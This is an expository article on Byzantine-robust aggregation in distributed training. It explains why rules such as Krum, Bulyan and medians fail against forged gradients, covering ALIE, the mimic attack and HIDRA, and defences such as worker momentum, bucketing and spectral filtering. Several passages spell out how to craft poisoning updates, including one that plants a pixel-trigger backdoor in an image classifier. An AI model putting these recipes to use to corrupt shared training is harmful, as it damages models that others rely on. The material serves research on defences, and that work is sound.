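The evidence on attacks is weaker. In that study's omniscient attack, six of 20 gradients were the negative sum of the honest ones multiplied by $10^{20}$. In another, corrupt workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200. Forgeries this large are the easiest to exclude because they sit at the ends of every sorted list and get enormous Krum scores. El Mhamdi remarks in his slides that experiments can't prove resilience and that an attack can only prove vulnerability. Neither attack tests a rule against a more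 careful attacker, who would keep each forged gradient about as far from the honest ones as they are from one another.

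## How high dimension gives an attacker room

Within a year of Krum's publication, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described a more careful attack in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). They showed that when a model has many parameters, a forged gradient can be as close to the honest gradients as they are to one another and still have a very large value for one parameter. Their attack ruined small image classifiers trained with Krum and similar rules. They also proposed a new rule, Bulyan, to stop it.

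### Why a distance misses a large error

Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median all judge a gradient by its distance from other points:

$$\|g-h\|=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}(g_j-h_j)^2}$$

Euclidean distance depends on the sum of the squared differences between coordinates, not on which coordinates differ. A vector that differs from another by 1 on each of four coordinates is at distance 2 from it, and so is a vector that differs by 2 on one coordinate and matches on the other three. With $d$ coordinates, a difference of $\delta$ on each gives a distance of $\sqrt{d\,\delta^2}=\delta\sqrt d$, and so does a difference of $\delta\sqrt d$ on a single coordinate. At the same distance, an error concentrated on one coordinate is therefore $\sqrt d$ times as large as each of the errors spread evenly over all $d$.

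Suppose that honest gradients differ by 0.01 on each of 80,000 coordinates, which puts them about 2.8 apart. An attacker could copy one of them, change a single coordinate by 2.8, and stay as close to the original as any other honest gradient is. That change is about 280 times the normal disagreement on a coordinate. With a billion parameters and the same 0.01 difference, the honest gradients would lie 316 apart, and the attacker could change one coordinate by 316. Per-coordinate noise may well be smaller in the larger model, so 316 is only an illustration, but at any noise level the attacker can change one coordinate by $\sqrt d$ times the normal disagreement, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

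The dimension $d$ that matters here is the number of model parameters, which is also the number of entries in the gradient. Summaries often speak of "high-dimensional data", which wrongly suggests that the problem comes from inputs with many pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while a network that classifies it using one hidden layer of 100 units and ten output classes has 79,510 parameters. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) defines $d$ the same way when it lists growth of the error with $d$ as a common problem of robust rules.

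Measuring distance differently does not solve the problem. If the server raises the differences to the power $p$ instead of squaring them, and takes the $p$-th root of the sum, an attacker can hide an error of $d^{1/p}$ times the normal disagreement in a single coordinate. With 80,000 parameters, that is 17 times for $p=4$, compared with 280 times for squared differences. As $p$ grows, the distance approaches the largest difference on any one coordinate, so a large error in one coordinate is no longer hidden. But an attacker can then shift every coordinate by 0.01, which moves the gradient by 2.8 in Euclidean distance while the server measures only 0.01.

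### How much gets past each rule

El Mhamdi and colleagues turned this into a simple attack. The attacker averages the honest gradients, adds a number $\gamma$ to one coordinate, and has all $f$ Byzantine workers send the result. The attacker then looks for the largest $\gamma$ that the aggregation rule still accepts.

An attacker gains an advantage by starting from the average of the honest gradients. If those gradients have independent noise of total variance $\sigma^2$, the squared distance between any two is about $2\sigma^2$, but the squared distance from each to the average is only about $\sigma^2$. A forged gradient at distance $\gamma$ from the average is therefore at a squared distance of about $\sigma^2+\gamma^2$ from each honest one.

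Of the $n-f-2$ neighbours that count towards a forged gradient's Krum score, $f-1$ are the other copies, at distance zero, so only $n-2f-1$ honest gradients add to it. When $\gamma$ is at least $\sigma$, an honest gradient's neighbours are all honest and its score is $2\sigma^2(n-f-2)$. Krum picks the forgery as long as its score is lower, which means

$$\gamma<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{n-2f-1}}$$

With a single attacker, the square root is 1 and the leeway is $\sigma$. At Krum's limit of $n=2f+3$, the square root is $\sqrt f$ and the leeway is $\sigma\sqrt f$. El Mhamdi and colleagues also found that Krum's leeway grows with both $f$ and $\sqrt d$. The $\sqrt d$ comes from $\sigma$, which is $\sqrt d$ times the noise on a single coordinate when all coordinates are equally noisy.

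The same reasoning covers other rules. Multi-Krum averages the $f$ forgeries with honest gradients, which multiplies Krum's leeway by $f/(n-f)$. Each forgery pulls the geometric median with full force along the chosen coordinate, while each honest gradient pulls back only weakly because it lies mostly in other directions. The forces balance at a shift of $\sigma f/\sqrt{n(n-2f)}$. The coordinate-wise median uses only the values on the attacked coordinate, so the attacker can only push it to a higher-ranked honest value.

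For 39 workers and 80,000 parameters, with honest gradients that typically differ by 0.01 per coordinate (so $\sigma=2$), these are the largest shifts on one coordinate:

| Rule | 1 corrupt worker | 9 corrupt | 18 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 2.0 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | 0.05 | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| Geometric median | 0.05 | 0.63 | 3.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

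The honest noise on each coordinate is about 0.007 in this setting, and only the coordinate-wise median keeps the attacker's shift near that size. The figures assume that the noise is normally distributed, independent across coordinates and equally large on each, which is untrue of real gradients. Unequal noise mostly helps the attacker, who can choose a coordinate on which the honest workers nearly agree. But if a few honest gradients lie unusually close together, their Krum scores fall and the attacker must use a smaller $\gamma$.

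### From a wrong gradient to a worse model

The damage from a persistent error of this kind depends on the shape of the loss. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* compares two losses with one parameter $w$, assuming the attacker can change the aggregated gradient by up to $\Delta$ at every step. One of them, $(w-1)^2$, has one minimum and slope $2(w-1)$. If $\Delta=0.1$, the attacker can cancel the slope only within 0.05 of the minimum, so training ends with a loss of at most 0.0025. Halving $\Delta$ cuts that maximum to a quarter.

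The other loss, $(w^2-1)^2/4$, has minima at $w=-1$ and $w=1$, with a small hill between them at $w=0$. The slope near the top of the hill is also tiny. With $\Delta=0.1$, an attacker can cancel it everywhere between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ and hold the parameter there, at a loss of about 0.25. If training starts at a random point between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, this happens half the time. A smaller $\Delta$ makes it less likely, but the loss when it happens is still about 0.25.

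The attacker can also push the parameter over the hill. The steepest slope between the hilltop and either bottom is about 0.385, so an attacker with a larger $\Delta$ can move a model that has already settled in one bowl into the other. The attack can then stop, because the honest gradients now point to the bottom of the new bowl. Both bowls are equally deep in this example, but in a neural network the attacker would look for a shallow one.

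A leeway of $\sqrt d$ matters because a slope of a few hundredths on a single coordinate is enough to keep a parameter in place against errors of the usual size, while Krum's leeway in the table is 2 or more. At a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker can use that leeway to move one parameter by at least 0.2 in the same direction at every step.

None of this contradicts the convergence theorems, which guarantee only a small gradient, because the gradient is also small at a shallow minimum. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) illustrates this with an artificial aggregation rule that is given the identities of the honest workers and always adds the largest error its robustness coefficient allows, in the same direction. The updates then match the gradient of a different loss, and training converges to the minimum of that loss.

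*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning*, the follow-up to the 2018 paper, formalizes the distinction by defining weak and strong Byzantine resilience. A rule is weakly resilient if training converges to a point where the gradient is zero. Strong resilience also requires each coordinate of the rule's output to be within $O(1/\sqrt d)$ of the same coordinate in some honest gradient.

The paper argues that weak resilience may be enough against an attacker with no more computing power than the server. Finding the most harmful vector that a rule would accept, to a precision of $\epsilon$, takes on the order of $nd/\epsilon$ operations, or $10^{20}$ per step with 100 workers, a billion parameters and $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$. But an attacker doesn't need the most harmful vector or nine digits of precision. The 2018 recipe needs only the honest average, which takes about $10^{11}$ additions here, and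 a rough value for $\gamma$. Running Krum 30 times to find a good $\gamma$ would take around $10^{15}$ operations. The main obstacle for most attackers would be seeing the honest gradients in time.

### Whether bad minima are a real danger

A serious objection to all this is that neural networks seem to have few bad minima. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) modelled the loss of a large network with mathematics from the physics of disordered magnets. In their model, the lowest minima lie in a narrow band of similar losses, and the number of minima outside the band falls exponentially as the network grows. Their experiments with real networks agreed with the model. Repeated runs of a large network gave similar test results, while small networks sometimes got stuck in poor minima. They concede that the model rests on "a number of possibly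 unrealistic assumptions", and they only conjectured that SGD always reaches the band.

If that picture is right, an attacker who moves a large network from one bowl to another would usually gain little. But results of this kind describe where training ends when it starts at random and receives honest noise, so they don't rule out bad regions. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that even a very simple classification problem can have arbitrarily bad local minima. In its example, SGD usually gets stuck in such a minimum when the network is small and reaches the best possible loss when the network is large enough. Larger networks may be safer in this respect, although a larger $d$ gives the attacker more leeway.

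A model with low training loss can also perform poorly on new data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained image classifiers on randomly labelled pictures, then continued with the correct labels. Plain SGD fit the correct labels perfectly, but accuracy on new pictures was up to 40% lower than after a random start. ResNet18, for example, scored 56% on CIFAR-10 instead of 85%. Plain SGD had moved the parameters only a short way from the bad starting point, far enough to fit the labels. An attacker who controls the early steps could therefore move a model into a bad region, where it can remain throughout later, honest training.

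### The 2018 experiments

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested their attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, 27 of the 57 workers were Byzantine. They attacked for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and then stopped, but another 950 epochs of honest training did not repair the damage. On CIFAR-10, 18 of 39 workers were Byzantine. The researchers also attacked the slow rule that picks the most compact subset of gradients, in a group of 11 workers, five of them Byzantine.

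They describe the effect on the two datasets as ranging from strong to "utmost". The effect also depended on the learning rate, which determines how far each accepted forgery moves the parameters.

These shares of corrupt workers, between 45% and 47%, are very large, and in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs they are the largest that Krum permits. At that limit the leeway is at its widest, 5.2 times $\sigma$ with 27 attackers and 4.2 times with 18. Krum's 2017 guarantee also holds there only if the noise is very low, below about 1/209 of the gradient's length when 27 of 57 workers are corrupt. If the noise in a single example's gradient is ten times the length of the true gradient, each worker would need a batch of more than four million examples, and MNIST has 60,000. So Krum's guarantee probably did not cover these experiments. They are good evidence that Krum fails when nearly half the workers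 are hostile, but much weaker evidence about the small corrupt shares that an operator is more likely to face.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* claims in its introduction that a single attacker can be enough, but none of its experiments used fewer than five. The calculation behind the table gives the claim some support, since one Byzantine worker can make Krum accept a shift of $\sigma$ on one coordinate. Against Multi-Krum or the geometric median with 39 workers, the shift shrinks to 0.05, which is still larger than the honest noise and doesn't average out as noise does. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, it could move the parameter by about 5, while the noise in the averaged honest gradient would move it by about 0.004. But an opposing slope of 0.05 would stop the drift. A single attacker could probably push one parameter a long way where the loss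 is flat, though the experiments did not test whether that would ruin a model.

The MNIST damage might also have been less lasting with different training. Liu and colleagues damaged networks by training them on random labels, then found that three common techniques together removed almost all the harm: data augmentation (randomly cropped and flipped copies of the pictures), a penalty on large weights, and momentum. Each technique alone repaired most of the damage in ResNet18, and momentum alone brought accuracy to 89.0%, compared with 89.2% from a random start. These experiments used no forged gradients, so the result may not carry over to attacks that do. It does suggest that how long an attack's effects last depends on how the honest training continues. A penalty on large weights seems especially likely to help against an attack that inflates a single parameter.

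### Bulyan

The defence that El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed combines a check on whole gradients with a check on each coordinate. It has two stages:

1. Run Krum and set the winner aside. Run Krum again on the remaining gradients, and continue until $n-2f-2$ gradients have been set aside.
2. For each coordinate, find the median of the values in the selected gradients, and average the $n-4f-2$ values closest to it.

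These counts are the ones in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). The 2018 version selects and averages two more.

Bulyan requires $n\ge4f+3$. It runs Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f-2$ gradients, which leaves the last run $2f+3$ to choose from, the fewest Krum can work with. The selected group must contain at least $2f+1$ gradients so that the honest ones outnumber the forged ones even if all $f$ forgeries are selected, and $n-2f-2\ge2f+1$ exactly when $n\ge4f+3$. With 39 workers, Krum tolerates 18 corrupt ones and Bulyan tolerates nine.

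With 11 workers, two of them corrupt, Bulyan selects five gradients and keeps the median of each coordinate. Suppose both forged gradients are selected and the five values on the attacked coordinate are $-0.004$, $0.003$, $0.010$, $2$ and $2$. The median is 0.010, the largest honest value, whereas Krum could have returned 2.

With at most $f$ forgeries among at least $2f+1$ selected gradients, the median of each coordinate lies between two honest values. Bulyan's second stage then discards the $2f$ values furthest from the median. If a forged value survives, at most $f-1$ of the discarded values were forged, so at least $f+1$ honest values lie at least as far from the median as the forged one. Bulyan's output on each coordinate is therefore no further from the median than some honest value. When the honest noise is spread evenly, that distance is on the order of $\sigma/\sqrt d$, the usual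 noise on one coordinate, so the factor of $\sqrt d$ is gone.

El Mhamdi and colleagues reach the same $O(\sigma/\sqrt d)$ bound with a less convincing argument. They bound the error of the whole vector, then divide by $\sqrt d$ in the last step. That division is valid only if the error is spread evenly over the coordinates, but their own attack concentrates it on one. The ranking argument fills this gap in the proof, except where honest workers disagree much more on some coordinates than on others. On those coordinates, the amount of honest disagreement determines how much room the attacker has.

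However, the ranking argument depends little on Krum. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean also confine the attacker to the honest range on each coordinate, and they tolerate nearly half the workers being corrupt. In the setting of the table, with nine of 39 workers corrupt, Bulyan selects 19 gradients. If nine of them are forged, the median is the largest of the ten honest values, about 0.011 from the honest average. This error is roughly 250 times smaller than Krum's 2.7, but about four times larger than the 0.003 of the plain coordinate-wise median, which uses all 39 workers. Krum helps by removing gradients that are far away as a whole, before they can do harm on many coordinates at once.

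Bulyan also takes more computation than the coordinate-wise rules, growing as $n^2d$ like Krum's. It needs the same low noise as Krum. With nine of 39 workers corrupt, the noise must be below about 1/18 of the gradient's length. In the 2018 runs with that many attackers, Bulyan trained as well as it would have if the server had used only the honest gradients, provided the batches were larger.

*Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), a survey with its own experiments, found that Bulyan and the trimmed mean lost little accuracy when every worker was honest, while Krum and the median lost the most. With four Byzantine workers, Bulyan was one of the two most stable rules. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* introduced a faster variant, Multi-Bulyan, which uses Multi-Krum's averages in place of single gradients. With 11 honest workers,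 it was almost as accurate as averaging. For ten million parameters on a graphics card, it ran faster than the median function in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with up to 15 workers. *Garfield* (2020), which presents a software system for Byzantine-resilient training, recommends Bulyan for models with millions of parameters that face a strong adversary.

Bulyan prevents a large error on any one coordinate, but small errors on all of them can still add up. A shift of 0.007 on each of 80,000 coordinates moves the gradient a Euclidean distance of about 2, as far as a lone attacker could move it under Krum by changing one coordinate. Later attacks got past Bulyan in this way.

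### Checking every direction

To limit the total error, an aggregation rule has to check combinations of coordinates as well as each one separately. If forged gradients are all shifted slightly in the same way on thousands of coordinates, no single coordinate looks unusual, but the gradients as a group vary more than expected along the direction of the combined shift.

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, use this to divide rules into weak and strong. They measure error against the honest variance in whichever direction it is largest. If $s$ is the square root of that variance, then up to constants and logarithms the worst-case errors are

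$$\text{weak: } s\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}\,d}\qquad\qquad\text{strong: } s\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median are all weak rules. With nine of 39 workers corrupt, $s=0.007$ and 80,000 parameters, the formulas give about 0.96 for a weak rule and 0.003 for a strong one.

A strong rule computes the direction in which the received gradients vary most. If the variance there is higher than honest workers would produce, the rule removes or down-weights the gradients that lie far from the rest in that direction, and it repeats this until no direction has excess variance. The server needs a rough estimate of the variance among honest gradients, which it can get from a small set of clean examples. An attacker can still shift the average a little, but any large shift makes the forged gradients stand out in the direction of the shift.

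Researchers disagree about which rules depend on $d$, partly because they measure error differently. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) describes the geometric median as dimension-independent, but it compares the error with the overall distance between honest gradients, which already contains the $\sqrt d$. Choudhary and colleagues class the geometric median as weak. The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ also hides the dependence on $d$, because it multiplies the total variance. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) criticises the usual definition of robustness for obscuring the role of dimension, and shows that a version based on the largest variance in any direction can improve the error by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$.

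For years the obstacle to strong rules was computation. An exact search for the direction of largest variance takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, which is about $5\times10^{14}$ for 80,000 parameters and $10^{27}$ for a billion. Choudhary and colleagues argued that this difficulty is inherent, because a fast strong rule would also give a fast way to approximate that direction for a broad class of inputs. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) has since presented a faster strong rule, RandEigen, which worked in the paper's experiments with 20% of the gradients corrupt. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses RandEigen and gives the rule's running time as roughly $nd$, about the same as averaging.

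Even a perfect rule would leave some dependence on $d$. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* proves that when each of $n$ workers holds $b$ examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n\sqrt b}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{nb}}$$

The term with $d$ comes from limited data and would be there without an attack. The attackers' term doesn't contain $d$, so the $\sqrt d$ leeway is a weakness of particular rules, and a server with enough compute to check every direction can remove it.

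## Attacks inside normal variation and defences that use time

Bulyan keeps every coordinate of the update close to some honest value. But *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do serious damage while staying within the range of honest values. The attack, which later papers call ALIE, shifts every coordinate by about one standard deviation of the honest values, in the same direction at every step. It worked against Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, and the attacker needs to see only the corrupt workers' data.

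### A small shift on every coordinate

The corrupt workers first compute honest gradients from their own data. From these they estimate the mean $\bar g_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ of the honest values on each coordinate $j$. They then all send the same forged gradient, whose coordinates are

$$\bar g_j+z\,s_j$$

(Workers in the paper send updated parameters instead of gradients, but the arithmetic is the same.) The attacker wants $z$ to be large, but the median falls on a forged value only if $\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor-f$ honest values lie beyond it. With 24 of 50 workers corrupt, that is two honest workers, or 4% of all workers. In a normal distribution, 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attacker can use $z=1.75$. With 12 of 51 corrupt, 14 honest values have to lie beyond the forged one, and $z$ drops to about 0.6.

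The forgery looks normal at any single step. At $z=1$, about 16% of honest values on any coordinate lie further from the mean on the same side. If 41 workers are honest, that is six or seven of them, and a check on that coordinate can't reject the forgery without rejecting them too. Distance checks also fail, because the forgery lies about $\sigma$ from the honest mean, just as an honest gradient does. Its identical copies get the best Krum scores. By the same calculation as for a shift on a single coordinate, Krum with ten of 51 workers corrupt picks the forgery for any $z$ up to about 1.26.

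The damage accumulates over many steps. Suppose the server uses the coordinate-wise median, ten of 51 workers are corrupt, and $z=1$. The forgeries shift the median by about 0.31 standard deviations on each coordinate, while honest noise moves it by about 0.2 in either direction. Over 100 steps, the noise mostly cancels and adds up to about 2 standard deviations times the learning rate, while the forged shift always has the same sign and adds up to 31 standard deviations times the learning rate. The parameter moves the wrong way wherever the true slope is smaller than $0.31\,s_j$ and opposes the shift. This happens on more and more coordinates as training approaches a minimum, because the slopes shrink and the noise usually doesn't.

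### Losses under each rule

To find out how large a shift must be to do harm, Baruch and colleagues first applied it to every worker, with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, $z=0.5$ cut accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, and $z=1$ cut it to 20.9%. On MNIST, $z=1$ only cut it from 96.1% to 82.4%. They attribute the difference to task difficulty. Honest workers agree more closely on an easy task, so the attacker can make only a smaller shift while staying within their normal variation.

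They then ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 20% of workers corrupt and $z=1$:

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The losses must be relative to the original 59.6%, since a fall of 66 points would be impossible. Krum does worst because it returns a forged gradient unchanged, and it lost 33% with only 5% of workers corrupt. Averaging does best because it reduces the shift to a fifth of its size, but this doesn't justify going back to averaging, since the attacker can have one corrupt worker send an enormous vector in case the server averages.

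Bulyan does worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage concentrates the forgeries. With 12 of 51 workers corrupt, the most Bulyan allows, the 2018 version used in these runs selects 27 gradients. These can include all 12 forgeries, which then make up 44% of the gradients that reach the coordinate-wise stage. For 12 corrupt among 27, the attacker's formula gives a $z$ of about 1.45 instead of 0.6. Bulyan's output is still guaranteed to stay near an honest value on each coordinate, but that value can be far from the mean.

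Much smaller shifts are enough to plant a backdoor. With 12 of 51 workers corrupt and $z$ capped at 0.2, the attackers trained their copies of the model to output the label 0 whenever the 25 pixels in an image's upper-left corner were at full brightness. Their training loss also penalised each parameter's distance from its honest mean, measured in units of $z\,s_j$, and they clipped any values still outside the permitted range. Against Bulyan on MNIST, the trigger worked on 99.9% of images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%. On CIFAR-10 it worked on 84.3%, and ordinary accuracy fell by nearly eight points. Averaging mostly resisted this version of the attack, but a stronger version on MNIST succeeded against it every time.

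### Why the server has to remember

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) ran ALIE against a deeper network, ResNet-20, and every robust rule they tried lost significant accuracy. They also proved that this is unavoidable for any rule that uses only the current step.

A simplified version of their proof has one parameter $w$ and 100 workers. In one scenario, all the workers are honest and the loss has its minimum at $w=0.2$. Each worker's gradient is usually $w$, but 5% of the time it is $w-4$, which gives the correct average of $w-0.2$. In the other scenario, the minimum is at $w=0$ and honest workers always send $w$, but 20 workers are corrupt. In each round, about five of them send $w-4$ and the rest behave honestly. In both scenarios, the server receives about 95 copies of $w$ and five of $w-4$. A rule that uses only the gradients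 cannot distinguish the scenarios, so in one of them it ends up at least 0.1 from the minimum, however long it trains.

What separates the scenarios is who sends the unusual gradients. If everyone is honest, all 100 workers send $w-4$ sooner or later, but in the attack it is always the same 20. A server that tracks workers across rounds can therefore find out. One that doesn't is left with an error in the loss of at least the order of

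$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the bowl curves. This applies to Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both medians. It also applies to servers that do remember if the attacker can corrupt different workers in each round, as Chen and colleagues allowed in 2017.

### Worker momentum

The remedy in *Learning from History* is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, its momentum, in place of the latest one:

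$$m_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}+\beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ averages gradients over roughly the last ten steps, and with $\beta=0.99$ over roughly the last hundred. Each worker's gradients must be averaged separately, before aggregation. Many training setups apply momentum at the server instead, but by then the update already contains the forged shift, and averaging over steps preserves it.

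Suppose the honest gradients on some coordinate have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and ALIE attackers send 0 at every step. Without momentum, the forged value is one standard deviation below the mean, and 16% of honest values are even lower. Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ reduces the honest standard deviation to 0.23, which puts the forged value 4.4 standard deviations below the mean. With $\beta=0.99$, it is 14 standard deviations below. To stay within one standard deviation at $\beta=0.9$, the attackers have to send 0.77, which does less than a quarter of the damage per step.

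A long average includes gradients from older parameters, so the learning rate has to be small enough that the gradient changes little in the meantime. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore tie the two together in their proof, with a smaller learning rate going with a longer average. Over $T$ steps, the average squared gradient then shrinks, up to constants, like

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac1n+\frac fn\Big)}$$

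This goes to zero as training continues, which no memoryless rule can guarantee. Robustness still slows training down. With 25 workers, five of which are corrupt, the bracket is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so reaching the same accuracy takes about six times as many steps as with no attack. Adding workers barely helps if the corrupt share stays the same, because $f/n$ doesn't shrink.

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with a new rule, centred clipping, which starts from the previous step's aggregate $v$ and limits how far any worker can pull it:

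$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(m_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|m_i-v\|}\Big)$$

With centred clipping, each corrupt worker can move the result by at most $\tau/n$, and the rule takes about as much computation as averaging. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping with momentum came very close to training without an attack, both under ALIE with five corrupt workers and under a related attack in which 11 corrupt workers sent a negative multiple of the honest average. The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers at most 10% corrupt workers and contains a constant of 4,000, which the paper notes was not optimised.

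Momentum also requires the same workers to take part repeatedly. In a federated system with millions of phones, only a small subset takes part in each round, and a phone that appears once has no history to average. The same is true of a training example that enters one batch per pass through the data.

### Honest workers with different data

Momentum removes the noise from random sampling but not the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$. A phone whose owner writes in a rare language sends unusual gradients in the same direction every round, just as a patient attacker would. If the server ignores these gradients, the model may never learn the language, but if it accepts them, an attacker can send the same ones. Observing more rounds doesn't let the server distinguish the two, so an error of the order of $(f/n)\,\zeta^2$ remains whatever the algorithm.

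The mimic attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) involves no forgery. Every corrupt worker copies the same honest worker, so that worker's data count several times over. In a test on MNIST with five of 25 workers corrupt, the attack did little when all workers had similar data. When each honest worker held only some of the digits, Krum's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.3%, the coordinate-wise median's from 90.8% to 64.3%, and the geometric median's from 92.9% to 78.9%. Averaging stayed at 92.7%, since copies of one honest worker shift an average only slightly.

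Robust rules can lose accuracy on such data even with no attacker, because they rely on a typical gradient and this data has none. In one test, workers held different digits from a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4% because it learned only the two or three most common digits.

Bucketing makes the gradients more alike before aggregation. The server shuffles them, splits them into small groups, averages each group, and applies its usual rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance among honest inputs, but one corrupt gradient corrupts its group's average, so the corrupt share can double. With 25 workers, five of them corrupt, pairs give 13 groups, of which at most five are corrupt. Groups of three would give only nine, of which five could be corrupt, a majority. Because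 the server reshuffles at every step, the rule does not ignore any honest worker's data for long. Under the mimic attack, pairs raised accuracy to 91.2% with the geometric median, but only to 53.2% with Krum.

Allouah and colleagues object that shuffling reduces the variance only on average, and that an unlucky shuffle can leave the server worse off. Their nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with the average of its $n-f$ closest, is deterministic. They compared the two on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them corrupt, and very different data on each worker. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the worst of five attacks, including ALIE and mimic. With no attack, averaging reached 98.0%.

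| Rule | On its own | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Every worker in these runs sent momentum with $\beta=0.9$, so the first column also shows how little momentum helps by itself when workers' data differ this much. Bucketing even hurt the geometric median, whose worst result with it came under ALIE. The theory behind mixing is weaker than the measurements. The proof shows that mixing turns a robustness coefficient $\kappa$ into at most

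$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

which is an improvement only if fewer than about one worker in nine is corrupt. With four of 17, the bound is worse after mixing than before, although accuracy was much better. Mixing still lost 19 points or more to the worst attack.

Heterogeneity may matter less for very large models. If a model can fit every worker's data at once, all honest gradients vanish at the same parameters. Honest workers' gradients then grow more alike as training goes on, and an attacker stands out. The bucketing paper proves convergence with no leftover error in this case, but only if honest gradients stay close to their average. If a fifth of workers are corrupt, those gradients may differ from their average by at most about 29% of its length, even when the constant that measures the aggregation rule's error is set to 1. Few federated systems are likely to meet this condition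 throughout training, although the constants in such proofs are often pessimistic.

### Spectral filtering and HIDRA

ALIE's shift is small on each coordinate but large in total, so a strong rule, which checks the variance in every direction, can catch it. Suppose honest gradients have standard deviation $s$ in every direction, and the forgeries sit at a distance $r$ from the honest mean. The variance along that line is about

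$$\Big(1-\frac fn\Big)s^2+\frac fn\Big(1-\frac fn\Big)r^2$$

The server filters only when this variance exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be well above $s^2$, or the server would also remove honest gradients. A common choice is $\sqrt{20}\,s^2$, about 4.5 times the honest variance. With 20% of workers corrupt, forgeries then avoid filtering only if $r$ is below about $4.8\,s$, so they can move the average by at most about $s$, whatever the dimension. With 80,000 parameters, an ALIE forgery at $z=1$ lies $283\,s$ from the mean, far beyond this limit. Differences between honest workers' data still weaken strong rules, because they increase $s$.

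Choudhary and colleagues designed HIDRA, an attack that reaches this limit. The corrupt workers place their gradients just inside the threshold, shifted from the honest mean toward zero, so the update shrinks and the model learns little. The harm stays within the theoretical bound if the rule checks the whole gradient. But finding the exact direction of largest variance takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 coordinates, and the time grows with $d^3$. Practical versions of the rule therefore split each gradient into chunks of 1,000 coordinates and filter each chunk separately.

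HIDRA attacks every chunk at once and can move each chunk's average by about $s$. The errors in different chunks are at right angles, so their total length grows with the square root of the number of chunks. For a model with 1.7 million parameters split into 1,700 chunks, the total error is about $41\,s$ instead of $s$. The error therefore grows with $\sqrt d$ again, though it is smaller by a factor of the square root of the chunk size.

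In experiments with 100 workers, 20 of them corrupt, HIDRA cut accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%. It lowered accuracy by 70 points on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and by 62 on CIFAR-10, where earlier attacks had lowered it by less than five. The server filtered out none of the forged gradients. When the attackers could see only their own workers' gradients, accuracy fell by 86, 65 and 26 points on the same three datasets. With only 5% of workers corrupt, accuracy fell by 74% on Fashion-MNIST, and with 10% corrupt it fell by more than 20% on CIFAR-10.

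Choudhary and colleagues describe the computational obstacle as fundamental, but their own figures give reason to doubt this. They note that an approximate search for the direction takes on the order of $n^2d$ operations, the same as Krum. For their CIFAR-10 model with 100 workers, that is about $2\times10^{10}$ operations, against $5\times10^{18}$ for the exact method. A server that can run the approximate search doesn't need chunks. RandEigen, the strong rule from 2025 that runs in roughly $nd$ operations, should also limit HIDRA to the small error that the theory allows. Choudhary and colleagues add that HIDRA isn't meant to be stealthy and that a defence designed for it could recognise it.

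### Attacks and defences in 2026

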